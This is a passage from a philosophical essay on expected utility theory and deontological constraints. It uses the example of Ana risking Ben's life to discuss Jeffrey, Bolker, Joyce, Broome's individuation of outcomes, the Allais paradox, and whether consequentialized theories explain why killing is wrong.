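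Bolker also assumes that we can always divide a proposition into more specific ones, so his theorem has no place for outcomes in Lazar's sense, which describe the world completely. The theorem also requires every proposition except contradictions to have a positive probability. If Ana is certain that she will never endanger anyone, the desirability of her endangering Ben is undefined. Bolker suggests leaving out propositions with zero probability, but a deontologist will want a theory that can explain why even someone like Ana shouldn't endanger people.

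Bolker's theorem also fixes the numbers less exactly than Savage's. If V and P represent someone's preferences, so do

V′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d) and P′(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d)

as long as ad is greater than bc, every probability stays positive and the total probability stays 1. For example, the transformation

V′ = 2,000V / (V + 1,950)

leaves refraining at 0 and a safe rescue at 50 but lowers killing Ben from −950 to −1,900. To compensate, the risk that Ana's act will kill him falls from 1% to about 0.5%. So here too, her preferences don't fully separate how bad it is to kill Ben from how likely she is to do it. Bolker and Jeffrey explain that other theories get more definite numbers because they assume preferences about more things, including gambles that may be causally impossible.

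The probabilities are unique if desirability has no upper or lower limit. This could be true of a theory on which every life saved and every killing counts equally, but not of an absolutist theory that caps the value of saving lives. According to Broome, other decision theories rule out unlimited utilities because they would let us construct gambles with infinite expected utility. We can't construct these gambles in Jeffrey's theory, because propositions keep the probabilities they already have.

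### News and causes

Suppose Ana once hit something on a dark road. She assumed it was a pothole, but it might have been a cyclist. She thinks that a willingness to endanger Ben would be a sign of recklessness, and that reckless drivers are more likely to have killed someone. So the probability that she killed a cyclist is 10% given that she acts now, and 2% given that she refrains. If killing the cyclist lowers desirability by 1,000, then

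V(Ana acts) = 40 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −60

V(Ana refrains) = 0 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −20

Jeffrey's formula therefore favours refraining, even though the five will then die. But nothing Ana does now can affect what happened on the road, so by refraining she only avoids some bad news about her character.

Broome discusses the same problem with an example from David Lewis. You and your twin must each act nice or nasty, and you care only about yourself. You each get 5 if you are both nice and 1 if you are both nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Suppose she is 90% likely to do whatever you do, because you think alike. Then being nice has a desirability of 4.5 and being nasty only 1.6. But your choice has no effect on hers, and whatever she does, you get more by being nasty.

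Broome accepts that Jeffrey's theory seems to give the wrong advice here but defends it as a theory of value. If you learned that you were going to be nice, you would have good reason to be pleased. This defence may suit Broome's purposes, since he uses the theory to study how the good of individuals adds up to the good of society, but it doesn't help us say what Ana ought to do.

James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) keeps Jeffrey's propositions but changes the probabilities. We replace P(S | A), the probability of S given the news that A is true, with P(S ‖ A), the probability that S would be the case if the agent did A:

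U(A) = Σ P(S ‖ A) × V(A and S)

The states must include everything important that the act can't affect. Otherwise, the bad news about the cyclist could still lower V(A and S). Let q be the probability that Ana killed a cyclist, which is now the same whether we suppose she acts or refrains. The utility of acting is 40 − 1,000q and that of refraining is −1,000q, so acting is better by 40 whatever q is. The risk to Ben stays at 1%, because Ana's act doesn't affect where he is standing.

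Her act is still part of the outcome, because if she acted, it would be true that she acted. We can therefore count her killing Ben as part of the outcome without treating it as an effect of her act.

Joyce treats learning something and imagining that it were so as two kinds of supposition, and his representation theorem covers both. To get unique probabilities, he supplements the agent's preferences with a ranking of propositions by how likely she thinks they are. Savage's theory doesn't need this ranking, because the probabilities of its states don't depend on what the agent does. A deontologist can use the propositions without adopting Jeffrey's formula. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* similarly distinguishes a framework for describing beliefs and preferences from a rule for choosing.

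### Lotteries

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory, from the 1940s, is older and simpler than Savage's or Jeffrey's. It takes the probabilities as given. The agent ranks lotteries, which can combine any outcomes with any probabilities, and her ranking must be complete and transitive. It must also be continuous, so that if lottery L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. Independence, the most controversial condition, requires that L be at least as good as L′ if and only if a mixture of L and M is at least as good as a mixture of L′ and M in the same proportions.

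We used lotteries to work out, from the 5% risk at which a theory's verdict changes, that killing Ben has a utility of −950. A lottery doesn't specify the states in which its prizes occur, so we avoid the problem of killing Ben when he is out of the way. But there must also be a lottery that gives Ana an equal chance of D and K. If she knew that Ben was in the way, she could get those probabilities by tossing a coin and acting only if it landed heads. But if outcomes include everything she does, they would then include her leaving the decision to a coin. So some lotteries are impossible too, though the problem is less severe than in Savage's theory.

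| | Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Savage | Jeffrey and Bolker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent ranks | Lotteries with any probabilities | All functions from states to consequences | All propositions except contradictions |
| Source of the probabilities | Given in advance | Her preferences | Her preferences |
| Where Ana's act appears | In the prizes | As a function, and again in the consequences | As a proposition |
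| Impossible options | Some mixtures of prizes | Many functions, including most constant acts | None |
| What remains arbitrary | The zero and unit of utility | The zero and unit of utility | Also some of the balance between probability and utility, unless utility is unlimited in both directions |

Averaging is much weaker than Independence because it covers only combinations of propositions weighted by their actual probabilities, while Independence covers mixtures in any proportion.

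### Valuing the risk itself

Jeffrey's theory can also represent the view that Ana wrongs Ben by endangering him, whether or not he comes to harm. In *How Valuable are Chances?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2015) add propositions about objective chances, such as "Ana's act has a 4% chance of killing Ben". They reject what they call Chance Neutrality, the principle that once you know whether something happened, it no longer matters how likely it was. For example, they describe a mountaineer who doesn't want to be hurt but thinks a climb has little worth unless it is dangerous.

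Let L be the proposition that an act has certain chances of leading to various outcomes O. By Jeffrey's formula,

V(L) = Σ P(O | L) × V(O and L)

If Ana's beliefs match the known chances, as David Lewis's Principal Principle requires, then P(O | L) is the chance of O. If she also accepts Chance Neutrality, then V(O and L) equals V(O). The desirability of L is then the average of the outcomes' desirabilities, weighted by their chances, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. So anyone who accepts the Principal Principle but rejects this result must reject Chance Neutrality.

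In the last section, exposing Ben to a risk above 1% carried a fixed penalty of 15. This penalty conflicts with Chance Neutrality because it makes a rescue that leaves Ben unharmed worth less if the rescue exposed him to such a risk.

Stefánsson and Bradley support their position with a theorem by Matthew Rabin about money. Suppose that however rich you are, you would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If this is only because extra money is worth less to you the more you have, you must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large. Refusing the first bet seems reasonable, but it shouldn't commit anyone to refusing the second. Stefánsson and Bradley conclude that we shouldn't explain all caution by the utilities of the prizes. Our absolutist had a similar problem, because capping the value of saving lives made Ana pass up a 90% chance of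 saving a million people. A penalty for endangering Ben affects only choices that put him at risk, though it doesn't produce an absolute ban on killing him.

The fixed penalty of 15 violates Independence. Suppose Ana can save two of the five safely, which is worth 20, or save all five at a 2% risk to Ben, which is worth 30 minus the penalty, or 15. She prefers to save two. Now suppose a fair coin is tossed first. If Ana wins the toss, she saves all five safely, and if she loses, she carries out her plan. Before the toss, the plan to save all five has only a 1% chance of killing Ben, so it carries no penalty and is worth 40. The plan to save two is worth 35, so she now prefers the plan to save all five. Rejecting Chance Neutrality doesn't always violate Independence, because someone could value the chances of different goods independently.

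This freedom also seems to allow the arbitrary theory from the last section, which permits Ana to act at a risk of 1% or 4% but forbids it at 2.5%. Stefánsson and Bradley say that their approach doesn't trivialize decision theory, since it adds only objective chances to what an agent can care about. Bolker's conditions also still limit the theory. If Ana knows that the risk is either 1% or 4%, averaging requires acting to rank between acting at 1% and acting at 4%. She may therefore act, even if she thinks the two risks are equally likely, so that her own probability of killing Ben is 2.5%. But the conditions do little to restrict the theory's verdicts about risks that Ana knows exactly.

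### What would have happened

In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson extend Jeffrey's theory to propositions about what would have happened. In their example, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally. Many people would rather toss a coin than give the kidney to either patient outright. If an outcome specifies only who gets the kidney, expected utility theory can't represent this preference, because an average of two utilities can't be higher than both. But we might think Bob's getting the kidney is better if Ann would have got it had the coin landed differently. We might also think it bad that Ben would have died if he had been standing a metre to the left.

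Someone who thinks this rejects what Bradley and Stefánsson call ethical actualism, the idea that only what actually happens matters. She can still accept separability, which says that the value of what would happen in one state doesn't depend on what would happen in the others. For example, she might mind just as much that Ben would have died in one state, whatever would have happened in the others. People who prefer to toss a coin for the kidney reject separability as well as ethical actualism, because they care how Bob's fate in one state relates to his fate in the other.

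Bradley and Stefánsson prove, under a standard assumption about conditionals, that an agent who maximizes desirability also maximizes expected utility, as they define it, only if she accepts both ethical actualism and separability. She must also believe that what is actually true is probabilistically independent of what would have been true otherwise. They think this last requirement is much too strong. For example, if you know there is a prize in one of two boxes, and the box you open is empty, you can be sure you would have won by opening the other.

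Bradley and Stefánsson's definition of expected utility is demanding because it applies even to incomplete descriptions of consequences. A defender of the theory could apply it only to complete descriptions, but they reply that the theory would still require complete descriptions to be independent of each other. The defender could also write a near miss into the description of what actually happened, as we did when we recorded that Ana endangered Ben. They think this would leave it unclear what makes the outcome worse, whereas a proposition about what would have happened shows how the outcome relates to Ana's act. But they admit that their explanation is incomplete, because it doesn't show why events that never happened should matter morally.

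## How finely outcomes may be distinguished

Each detail we have added to Ana's outcomes has made expected utility theory consistent with a verdict it would otherwise have contradicted. But if we may add a detail whenever the theory conflicts with a verdict, the theory can never rule anything out. John Broome turned this worry into an argument about rationality in general in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991) and in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). His argument requires only transitivity and doesn't involve probabilities.

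### Maurice's holidays

Broome's traveller, Maurice, prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But given a choice between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. Filipović (2024) explains in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* that Maurice doesn't feel like a coward when he chooses Rome over the mountains, because he thinks of that choice as cultured.

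Mamou reconstructs Broome's argument in seven steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice seems rational, but his preferences form a cycle: home > Rome > mountaineering > home.
3. We can remove the cycle by splitting "home" into two outcomes, according to what he turned down. His ranking is then: home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering.
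4. If we may always split outcomes like this, we can remove any cycle, and transitivity forbids nothing.
5. To prevent this, we must either restrict which outcomes count as different or require people to be indifferent between some of them.
6. Someone who thinks that no single preference is irrational can do neither.
7. Such a person must therefore accept that rationality allows any pattern of choices whatever.

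Step 4 holds because the trick doesn't depend on Maurice's reasons. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can always distinguish "A when the alternative is B" from "A when the alternative is C" and put them at opposite ends of the ranking. Filipović applies this to Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of strong feelings about which shares are on offer together. His preferences look plainly irrational, but splitting "Fiat" in two makes them transitive.

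### Broome's two remedies

One remedy, which Broome calls the principle of individuation, splits an outcome in two when some difference between the two versions could justify preferring one of them, and otherwise treats them as a single outcome. He calls such a difference a justifier. The other remedy, a requirement of indifference, lets us split outcomes as finely as we like, but a rational person must be indifferent between any two that don't differ in a justifier.

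Broome says that the principle of individuation and the requirement of indifference amount to the same condition. Suppose that refusing to go mountaineering is not cowardly, and that Maurice's two ways of staying at home don't differ in any other way that matters. Under the principle of individuation, they are a single outcome, so the cycle returns. Under the requirement of indifference, they may be two outcomes, but Maurice must not prefer either. Yet he ranks home instead of Rome above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above home instead of mountaineering. By transitivity, he must then prefer home instead of Rome to home instead of mountaineering, which the requirement forbids. So both remedies imply that he is irrational. If refusing is cowardly, and cowardice is a justifier, both imply that his preferences are acceptable.

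Under the principle of individuation there is one outcome with one utility, and under the requirement of indifference there are two outcomes with the same utility. Either way, we have to decide which differences matter before transitivity can constrain our preferences.

A Humean cannot accept a requirement of indifference. Humeans, in Broome's sense, agree with David Hume that it isn't irrational to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of your finger. An extreme Humean stops there, while a moderate Humean adds that some preferences are irrational in combination, which is how many philosophers understand the axioms of decision theory. But a requirement of indifference makes a single preference irrational on its own, because it forbids Maurice to prefer one way of staying at home to the other, whatever else he prefers.

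The principle of individuation depends on which preferences are rational, though it may seem less objectionable because it concerns only how we describe outcomes. For a Humean, all preferences are rational, so any difference would make two outcomes distinct, and transitivity would again rule out nothing. Broome concludes that a moderate Humean must either become an extreme one or stop being a Humean.

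### Preferences that no choice could reveal

Broome's conclusion is about practical preferences, his term for preferences between options a person could actually choose between. After we split "home" by which trip Maurice turns down, transitivity still requires him to rank staying home instead of visiting Rome above mountaineering. But he could never face that choice, because if the alternative is mountaineering, that is the trip he turns down by staying home.

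In *Ethics out of Economics* (1999), Broome adopts a definition common in economics books, on which someone prefers A to B if she would choose A, given a choice between them. Even after the adjustment he says it needs to allow for indifference, we can't use it to work out what Maurice prefers between two options when he could never face a choice between them. So someone who observed every choice he could make would never see him violate transitivity.

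A requirement of indifference also concerns a preference that no choice could reveal, Maurice's preference between his two ways of staying at home. But it still restricts his choices, because if the two must be equally good, he can't choose home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering and mountaineering over home.

### Can the Humean escape?

James Dreier, in *Rational preference* (1996), is sympathetic to Humeanism and thinks Broome's remedies are too strict. Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he cares how the two options relate. If Maurice does care, and can imagine removing the cowardice and would then prefer home to mountaineering, his preferences are transitive. If he just hadn't noticed that they formed a cycle, he is irrational. Transitivity therefore still rules out some preferences, because it applies to imaginary choices as well as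 real ones.

Dreier also objects to Broome's principle, and Baccelli and Mongin endorse the objection in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (2021). We might be able to make sense of someone's choices by attributing an unusual preference to her, but that doesn't show that she has it. Cowardice, for example, might be a good reason to distinguish two outcomes but play no part in Maurice's thinking.

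Mamou replies with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. She wouldn't prefer staying home after turning down Rome to mountaineering, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, though her preferences seem just as reasonable. Dreier could answer that in her case we should split "Rome", since her reason concerns that outcome. Mamou thinks that people would then have to examine a great many impossible choices to find out whether they were rational.

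Filipović objects that Herb, the investor, passes the test too, because he could easily have all the imaginary preferences it demands. I think this depends on what Herb wants. If he wants only a high return, he has no reason to care which other shares are on offer, and even a Humean can criticize him for frustrating his own aim. If he hates certain pairings for their own sake, a Humean can call him strange but not irrational. So Dreier's view permits a great deal, since most cyclic preferences probably reflect some feeling about the alternatives.

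According to Mamou, Philip Pettit proposes that people fundamentally care about properties. For example, John wants to go to the cinema tonight, but his mother wants to spend the evening with him, so the outing has one property he likes and another he dislikes. Pettit concludes that decision theory depends on our everyday understanding of people's motives to determine which outcomes are the same. On this approach, outcomes differ if they differ in properties the agent desires or dislikes. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this is a separate answer from Dreier's, because these properties are just the agent's reasons for her preferences.

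Mamou himself rejects step 6. He argues that decision theory assumes a description that includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice's preferences are irrational if he cares only about his destination, but not if he also cares about cowardice. Which description is right is a question for a separate theory of representation, not for decision theory. A moderate Humean is committed only to a view about preferences under a given description, so she can accept whatever limits the theory of representation imposes.

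This protects the moderate Humean only by leaving the difficult part to a new theory, and Mamou admits that Broome's argument may apply to that theory. Filipović points out that if a description should include whatever matters to the agent, Herb can insist that the pairings matter to him. But if the theory can exclude them anyway, it implies that some of the things he cares about shouldn't count, which is what a Humean wanted to avoid. Jeffrey's decision theory doesn't help either. It ranks "home" somewhere between "home and a coward" and "home and not a coward", but Maurice can still say that he never chose between options as vague as "home".

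### The polite guest

Some familiar cases show what a legitimate split might look like. In one from Amartya Sen, which Mamou retells, a friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat the one you leave. You choose a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but between the two apples you politely take the small one. Your preferences therefore form a cycle.

Here we can remove the cycle by including what your friend eats in the outcome, without mentioning what you turned down. Eating the big apple while your friend has the small one is different from eating it while your friend has the orange, and consideration for your friend could justify a preference between the two. These outcomes can also occur in other choices, such as one between the big apple and a pear when your friend will have the small apple either way. We can therefore test the explanation against other choices,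 which we couldn't do if we just labeled each fruit with its alternative.

Sen drew attention to what economists call menu dependence, in which the available options affect a person's choice. Baccelli and Mongin discuss another of his examples, in which you accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but decline it when the same person also offers you cocaine. Walter Bossert represents "going for tea" as a set of two possible outcomes, tea in a house where people use cocaine and tea in a house where they don't. The offer of cocaine rules out the second. The menu can therefore affect your choice by giving you information, without changing what you value.

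Baccelli and Mongin still object that the redescription saves the usual consistency condition only trivially. The condition requires that if you choose something from a large menu, you also choose it from any smaller menu, contained in the first, that includes it. After the redescription, the smaller menu is no longer contained in the larger one, so the condition doesn't apply. They want the condition to imply the supposedly problematic choice, not merely permit it. That seems fair if the aim is to explain the choice, but a defender of the condition may only want to show that the guest isn't inconsistent.

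### Certainty, regret and disappointment

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known objection to expected utility theory. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, stresses that he meant it as a claim about how a rational person could choose and not just about how real people do. One of 100 numbered balls determines the prize, in millions of francs:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
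|---|---|---|---|
| Certain prize | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gamble against the certain prize | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| 11% chance of a prize | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% chance of a larger prize | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to prefer the certain prize to the gamble in the second row, but also to prefer the 10% chance of 500 to the 11% chance of 100. Together, these preferences violate the sure-thing principle, because the two options in each choice pay the same on balls 12–100, and the two choices are identical on balls 1–11.

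A common reply is that winning nothing is worse if you could have had 100 million for certain, because you will regret your choice. So "nothing, with regret" and "nothing, without regret" are different outcomes. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained that on this approach zero is no longer the same as zero. Baccelli and Mongin add that the reply is incomplete, because you may also regret taking the certain prize if one of the first ten balls would have won you 500 million. When we compare the options ball by ball and include every regret, the regrets are the same in both choices, because balls 12–100 give you nothing to regret. Regret of this kind therefore can't explain Allais's preferences.

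Disappointment works better, because it compares the prize with what the same gamble might have paid. The gamble offered as the alternative to the certain prize has an expected value of 139 million, compared with only 50 million for the 10% chance of 500 million, so winning nothing is more disappointing in the first gamble. Baccelli and Mongin show that this difference can produce Allais's preferences, but they object that it violates the principle it was meant to save, because balls 12–100 now affect how bad it is to draw ball 11.

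However, the violation occurs when outcomes are described only by money. If we included the disappointment in the outcome, we could still maximize expected utility. Schwarz suggests keeping the expected utility formula and restricting the utility function. For example, utility might depend only on the prize and on how far it falls short of the expected value. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, considered this approach unworkable for regret, and Schwarz concedes they may be right.

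Such a restriction has the same effect as a requirement of indifference. Two people who win nothing after expecting 50 million must have the same utility, whatever numbers were on the balls. Disappointment can distinguish the two outcomes of winning nothing only if it is real. Someone who expects to feel none and still insists on Allais's preferences needs a different justifier.

### The coin and the treat

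The case of the kidney that Ann and Bob both need is a version of an objection by the economist Peter Diamond. In Mark Machina's version, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them. As with the kidney, expected utility theory can't represent this preference if the outcomes record only who gets the treat.

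She can reply that a child who gets the treat after a fair toss has not been favoured over the other. If the treat has a utility of 12 after a fair toss and 10 otherwise, she ought to toss the coin. Fairness is a plausible justifier, but it doesn't justify every finer distinction between outcomes. Winning on heads is as fair as winning on tails, so these outcomes must have the same utility.

Once the coin has landed, the mother will give the treat to the winner and refuse to toss again. Verbeek, in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, argues that her preferences violate one of two consequentialist assumptions: that considerations irrelevant to her values shouldn't determine her choice, and that only what lies ahead should matter. If she cares only about who gets the treat, the toss is irrelevant, and if she cares about the toss itself, she is looking backwards.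 One response he considers is to include the toss in the outcome, so that she chooses between a treat fairly won and a treat awarded some other way. That makes her consistent, but if any past event can be part of a future outcome, the requirement to look only ahead no longer seems to exclude anything.

### Which of Ana's outcomes are different?

A deontologist can accept Broome's remedies more easily than a Humean can, because she already thinks that Ana ought to have some preferences and not others. Dreier's answer would be too weak for her. If outcomes differed only when the agent cared about the difference, an attacker who didn't care who did the killing would be under no constraint. So she needs justifiers that apply to people whatever they want, and these can be moral.

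Suppose the five survive and Ben is killed, either by Ana or by a stranger. Our original formula gives these outcomes utilities of −950 and 40 for Ana. If it makes no difference who killed Ben, the two utilities must be equal and the constraint disappears. According to Filipović, Broome's own theory ties justifiers to what makes an outcome better or worse. A deontologist who thinks Ben's death is equally bad whoever kills him would then fail the test. She would do better to say that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, and that this can justify Ana's preference even if the two outcomes are equally good.

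Even a moderate Humean accepts that preference. Hume's rule about means and ends, as Broome states it, forbids choosing the act with the less preferred result only if you have no intrinsic preference between the acts. Ana has an intrinsic preference because she objects to killing.

A deontologist who accepts this difference can use requirements of indifference to reject others. Suppose a theory permits Ana to take a 5% risk of killing Ben on Mondays but only a 1% risk on Tuesdays. By our usual calculation, saving the five while killing Ben has a utility of −950 on Mondays and −4,950 on Tuesdays. If the day of the week can't justify a preference, the two utilities must be equal, so the theory is inconsistent. Without such a requirement, the theory would be consistent with expected utility theory.

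It is harder to say whether "harmless and safe" differs from "harmless by luck". That depends on whether Ana wrongs Ben by endangering him even if he comes to no harm. The table gives her utilities under each answer, with the earlier penalty of 15 for risks above 1%. Refraining always has a utility of 0.

| Differences that count | Five saved, Ben never in danger | Five saved, Ben survives a 4% risk | Five saved, Ana kills Ben after a 4% risk | Highest permissible risk |
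|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who dies | 50 | 50 | 40 | No limit |
| Also who kills | 50 | 50 | −950 | 5% |
| Also whether Ana endangered Ben | 50 | 35 | −965 | 3.5% |
| Also whether the act is forbidden | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any limit, or none |

If being endangered counts as part of an outcome, we risk letting in the construction that writes the whole prospect into the outcome. Broome's remedies exclude part of this construction, because they require the same utility for two prospects that endanger Ben equally but differ in the chance of rain. But they don't obviously exclude the arbitrary theory that permits risks of 1% and 4% and forbids a risk of 2.5%. The difference between 2.5% and 4% might well justify preferring the smaller risk, so the outcomes count as different, and nothing in the wording of either remedy then forbids preferring the larger one. To exclude the theory,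 we also have to say which way the preference should go. The theory fails if a larger risk can't make an outcome better when the people saved and Ben's fate are the same.

### Writing "forbidden" into the outcome

Outcomes in the last row of the table include whether Ana's act was forbidden. People care about this, and it seems rational to prefer not to have done something wrong, so the principle of individuation apparently allows this distinction. Sometimes the distinction is harmless. If a court has ordered Ana not to act, the order exists before she decides, and she can reasonably assign lower utility to outcomes in which she breaks it.

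The reasoning becomes circular if we use the utilities to work out whether the act is forbidden. Without the penalty for endangering Ben, acting at a 3% risk has an expected utility of 20. Suppose that an act's being forbidden lowers its utility by 100. If we assume the act is forbidden, its expected utility is −80, so Ana ought to refrain. If we assume it is permitted, its expected utility is 20, so she may act. Each assumption leads back to itself, so Ana can't use the formula to find out whether the act is forbidden.

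Ranking an outcome low because the act was wrong is circular as an account of what makes acts wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, act-consequentialists think that the ranking of outcomes is the ultimate source of an act's rightness. They can't then use the act's wrongness to explain the ranking. The description "Ana kills Ben" avoids the circle because we can tell whether it is true without knowing whether she was permitted to kill him. "Ana violates Ben's rights" avoids it only if we can also identify his rights without knowing that, for instance by asking what he consented to.

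No choice could reveal how much the label matters to Ana. If her theory forbids the act in her circumstances, she can't choose between a forbidden version of it and a permitted version that is otherwise the same. But we can estimate the penalty for endangering Ben by comparing her verdicts about different risks and numbers of people saved.

Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura, whose work Baccelli and Mongin discuss, put the prohibition in a norm rather than in the outcomes. The norm removes the forbidden options from the menu, and the agent then chooses from the rest. This represents the polite guest without circularity, because we can state the norm of politeness without knowing what the guest prefers. But a norm for Ana would have to specify how large a risk to Ben is too large, so we would again need a threshold, which raises the same problems as the case of the two skiers.

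## Whether the rewritten theory explains why the act is wrong

Suppose a counterpart theory matches a deontologist's verdicts about Ana at every level of risk, and its outcomes mention that she kills Ben but never that the act is forbidden. The theory then avoids the circularity just discussed. But it also seems to imply that Ana ought to refrain because the outcome in which she kills Ben ranks too low. Many deontologists accept the verdict but reject this reason. They think killing Ben is wrong because of what it does to him.

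### A ranking copied from the verdicts

Nozick complained that rewriting theories in this way is gimmicky. The complaint seems fair if the rewriting uses the Footian Procedure, which copies the ranking from the theory's verdicts. Such a ranking can't explain why Ana ought to refrain, just as a league table can't explain why a team won its matches.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this is a problem only for people who want the ranking to explain something. Lazar only wants to calculate with it. Dreier thinks that theories with the same verdicts are notational variants, so for him the original theory is as much a gimmick as its counterpart. Portmore does want an explanation, but he supports the ranking with independent views about what people ought to prefer.

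S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* argues that Portmore and Dreier can't both be right. Dreier suspects that our idea of a good outcome has too little content to differ from our idea of what to choose. If so, "you may always bring about the best outcome" means only that you may always choose what is most worth choosing. That is true by definition, so it can't be what makes consequentialism attractive.

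Schroeder also thinks that many deontologists have a narrower idea of goodness. He cites a theory, described by Nozick, on which we should maximize the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Amounts of happiness can be traded off against each other, whereas under the ban an act is either permitted or forbidden. Someone who holds this theory can sensibly say that only happiness is a kind of goodness. The counterpart theory combines both considerations in a single ranking.

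### Wrong because dispreferred, or dispreferred because wrong

E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued in the 1920s and 1930s that even if broken promises are bad, they are bad only because it is wrong to break a promise. Similarly, perhaps Ana ought to prefer not to kill Ben because killing him would be wrong. If so, the counterpart theory can't explain why killing him is wrong by appealing to what Ana ought to prefer.

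In *Consequentializing Constraints*, Portmore defends the counterpart's order by appealing to the nature of action. Whenever we act intentionally, we are trying to make the world go a certain way, even if we aim only at doing the act itself, as someone does who runs for the sake of running. He finds it natural to conclude that what we ought to do depends on how we ought to want the world to go. It would be puzzling if morality forbade an act that would best achieve all the ends we ought to have. So if Ana ought to refrain, she must have some end that refraining achieves.

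Portmore thinks deontologists need such ends anyway. Someone who saves a life by breaking a trivial promise should still regret breaking it, which makes sense if keeping her promises is one of the things she ought to want. She also ought to want to save lives, which is why she ought to save one when no constraint is at stake. He argues that once we give all these ends their proper weights, a separate set of constraints adds no further verdicts.

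But a constraint can also match the verdicts of a theory of weighted ends, as one of Portmore's examples shows. Paola can spin a wheel that is certain to save 499 people but has a 50% chance of killing Aditya, an innocent bystander. Suppose a constraint forbids taking a chance n of killing someone unless this saves at least n × 1,000 people. Paola must not spin the wheel, because she would have to save at least 500. Someone who maximizes expected utility and counts killing a person as equal to losing 1,000 lives would also refuse, since the expected loss is equivalent to 500 lives and the gain is 499. Portmore objects that constraints have to become very elaborate to match all our verdicts, but we have to choose the weights of the ends just as carefully.

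We can still distinguish the two explanations by asking what would happen if one of their assumptions turned out to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who thinks that right acts are those God wills, and that God wills us to maximize happiness. If she became convinced that God wills us to torture children, she would have to conclude that doing so is right, whereas an ordinary utilitarian would not. Likewise, if Ana turned out to have no reason to prefer the outcome in which she refrains, Portmore would have to give up the constraint, but Ross could keep it. Deontologists who would side with Ross have good grounds for thinking that the counterpart theory misstates their reasons.

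### Clean hands

Emet (2010), in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, assumes that the better an outcome is, the more it deserves to be favoured. If Ana's killing Ben is worse relative to her than a stranger's killing him, she ought to disfavour it more, which Emet finds self-centred. And if she may not kill even to prevent fifty killings, she has to disfavour one killing by her more than fifty by other people.

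Emet compares this with our attitude to good deeds. Suppose that either you or Jane could help John, a stranger to you both, and that Jane would do it slightly better. If you still wanted to be the one who helped, you would be seeking glory. So our own good deeds don't seem to deserve special weight from us, and Emet sees no reason why our own misdeeds should.

Emet thinks that the reason not to kill Ben has to come from Ben, who has a claim against Ana that she not kill him. This claim is about what she does, and Ben has no further claim that she favour one outcome over another, except perhaps as a means to getting her to act properly. What Ana ought to do can therefore differ from what she ought to favour. Emet leaves open whether there are constraints and argues only that they can't be based on value.

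Christopher Howard (not the Howard who gives everyone a single ranking of first-person outcomes) makes a similar complaint. He calls the consequentialist's defence of constraints self-indulgent because it appeals to a preference for keeping your own hands clean, when the reasons to respect a constraint come from the victim's value.

Portmore replies that, in his Kantsequentialism, the respect we owe people shapes what we ought to do only by shaping what we ought to prefer. So even if the constraint ultimately comes from the victim's value, it may still depend on what the agent ought to prefer.

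To show that this isn't a concern for clean hands, Portmore adapts a case from Emet. You have given Valentino two doses of a slow poison, and Yasmin has given one dose each to Vladimir and Vasily. One dose is enough to kill. You now receive two doses of the only antidote, each of which counteracts one dose of poison. You can save Valentino, so that you won't have murdered anyone, or you can save Vladimir and Vasily. Someone who cared about clean hands would save Valentino. Portmore thinks you should save the other two, because you have already treated Valentino as a mere means and can't change that now.

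If Portmore is right, the formula we have been using for Ana gets this case wrong. It subtracts 10 for every death and another 990 for every person the agent kills. If you save Valentino, two people die but you have killed nobody, so the formula subtracts 20. If you save the other two, one person dies and you have killed him, so it subtracts 1,000. The formula therefore ranks saving Valentino higher. To get Portmore's verdict, we would have to subtract the 990 for treating someone as a mere means rather than for the resulting death.

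But then the formula would no longer protect Ben. On Portmore's definition, you treat someone as a means only if you intend their presence or participation to help you achieve your end. Ben's presence doesn't help Ana save the five, because he is merely in the way. Portmore's reason applies to killing someone because the Mafia demands it, but it doesn't explain why Ana shouldn't kill Ben. Portmore also suggests that people should have the end of minimizing the risk that they will commit murder, which could cover Ben, but this sounds much more like a concern for keeping one's own hands clean.

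Some deontologists will want a stronger kind of respect. According to S. Andrew Schroeder, Frances Kamm bases constraints on people's inviolability, the status of being someone whom others may not violate. Ana can't change whether Ben has this status, even by violating him, so she can't promote it. Assigning disvalue to violations is therefore not the same as valuing inviolability. Portmore also begins with a person's status, but he denies that people have a worth that we can never trade off against anything. He thinks such a worth would absurdly rule out killing in self-defence, and he allows one murder if it is the only way to prevent hundreds of others.

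### A preference instead of a relative value

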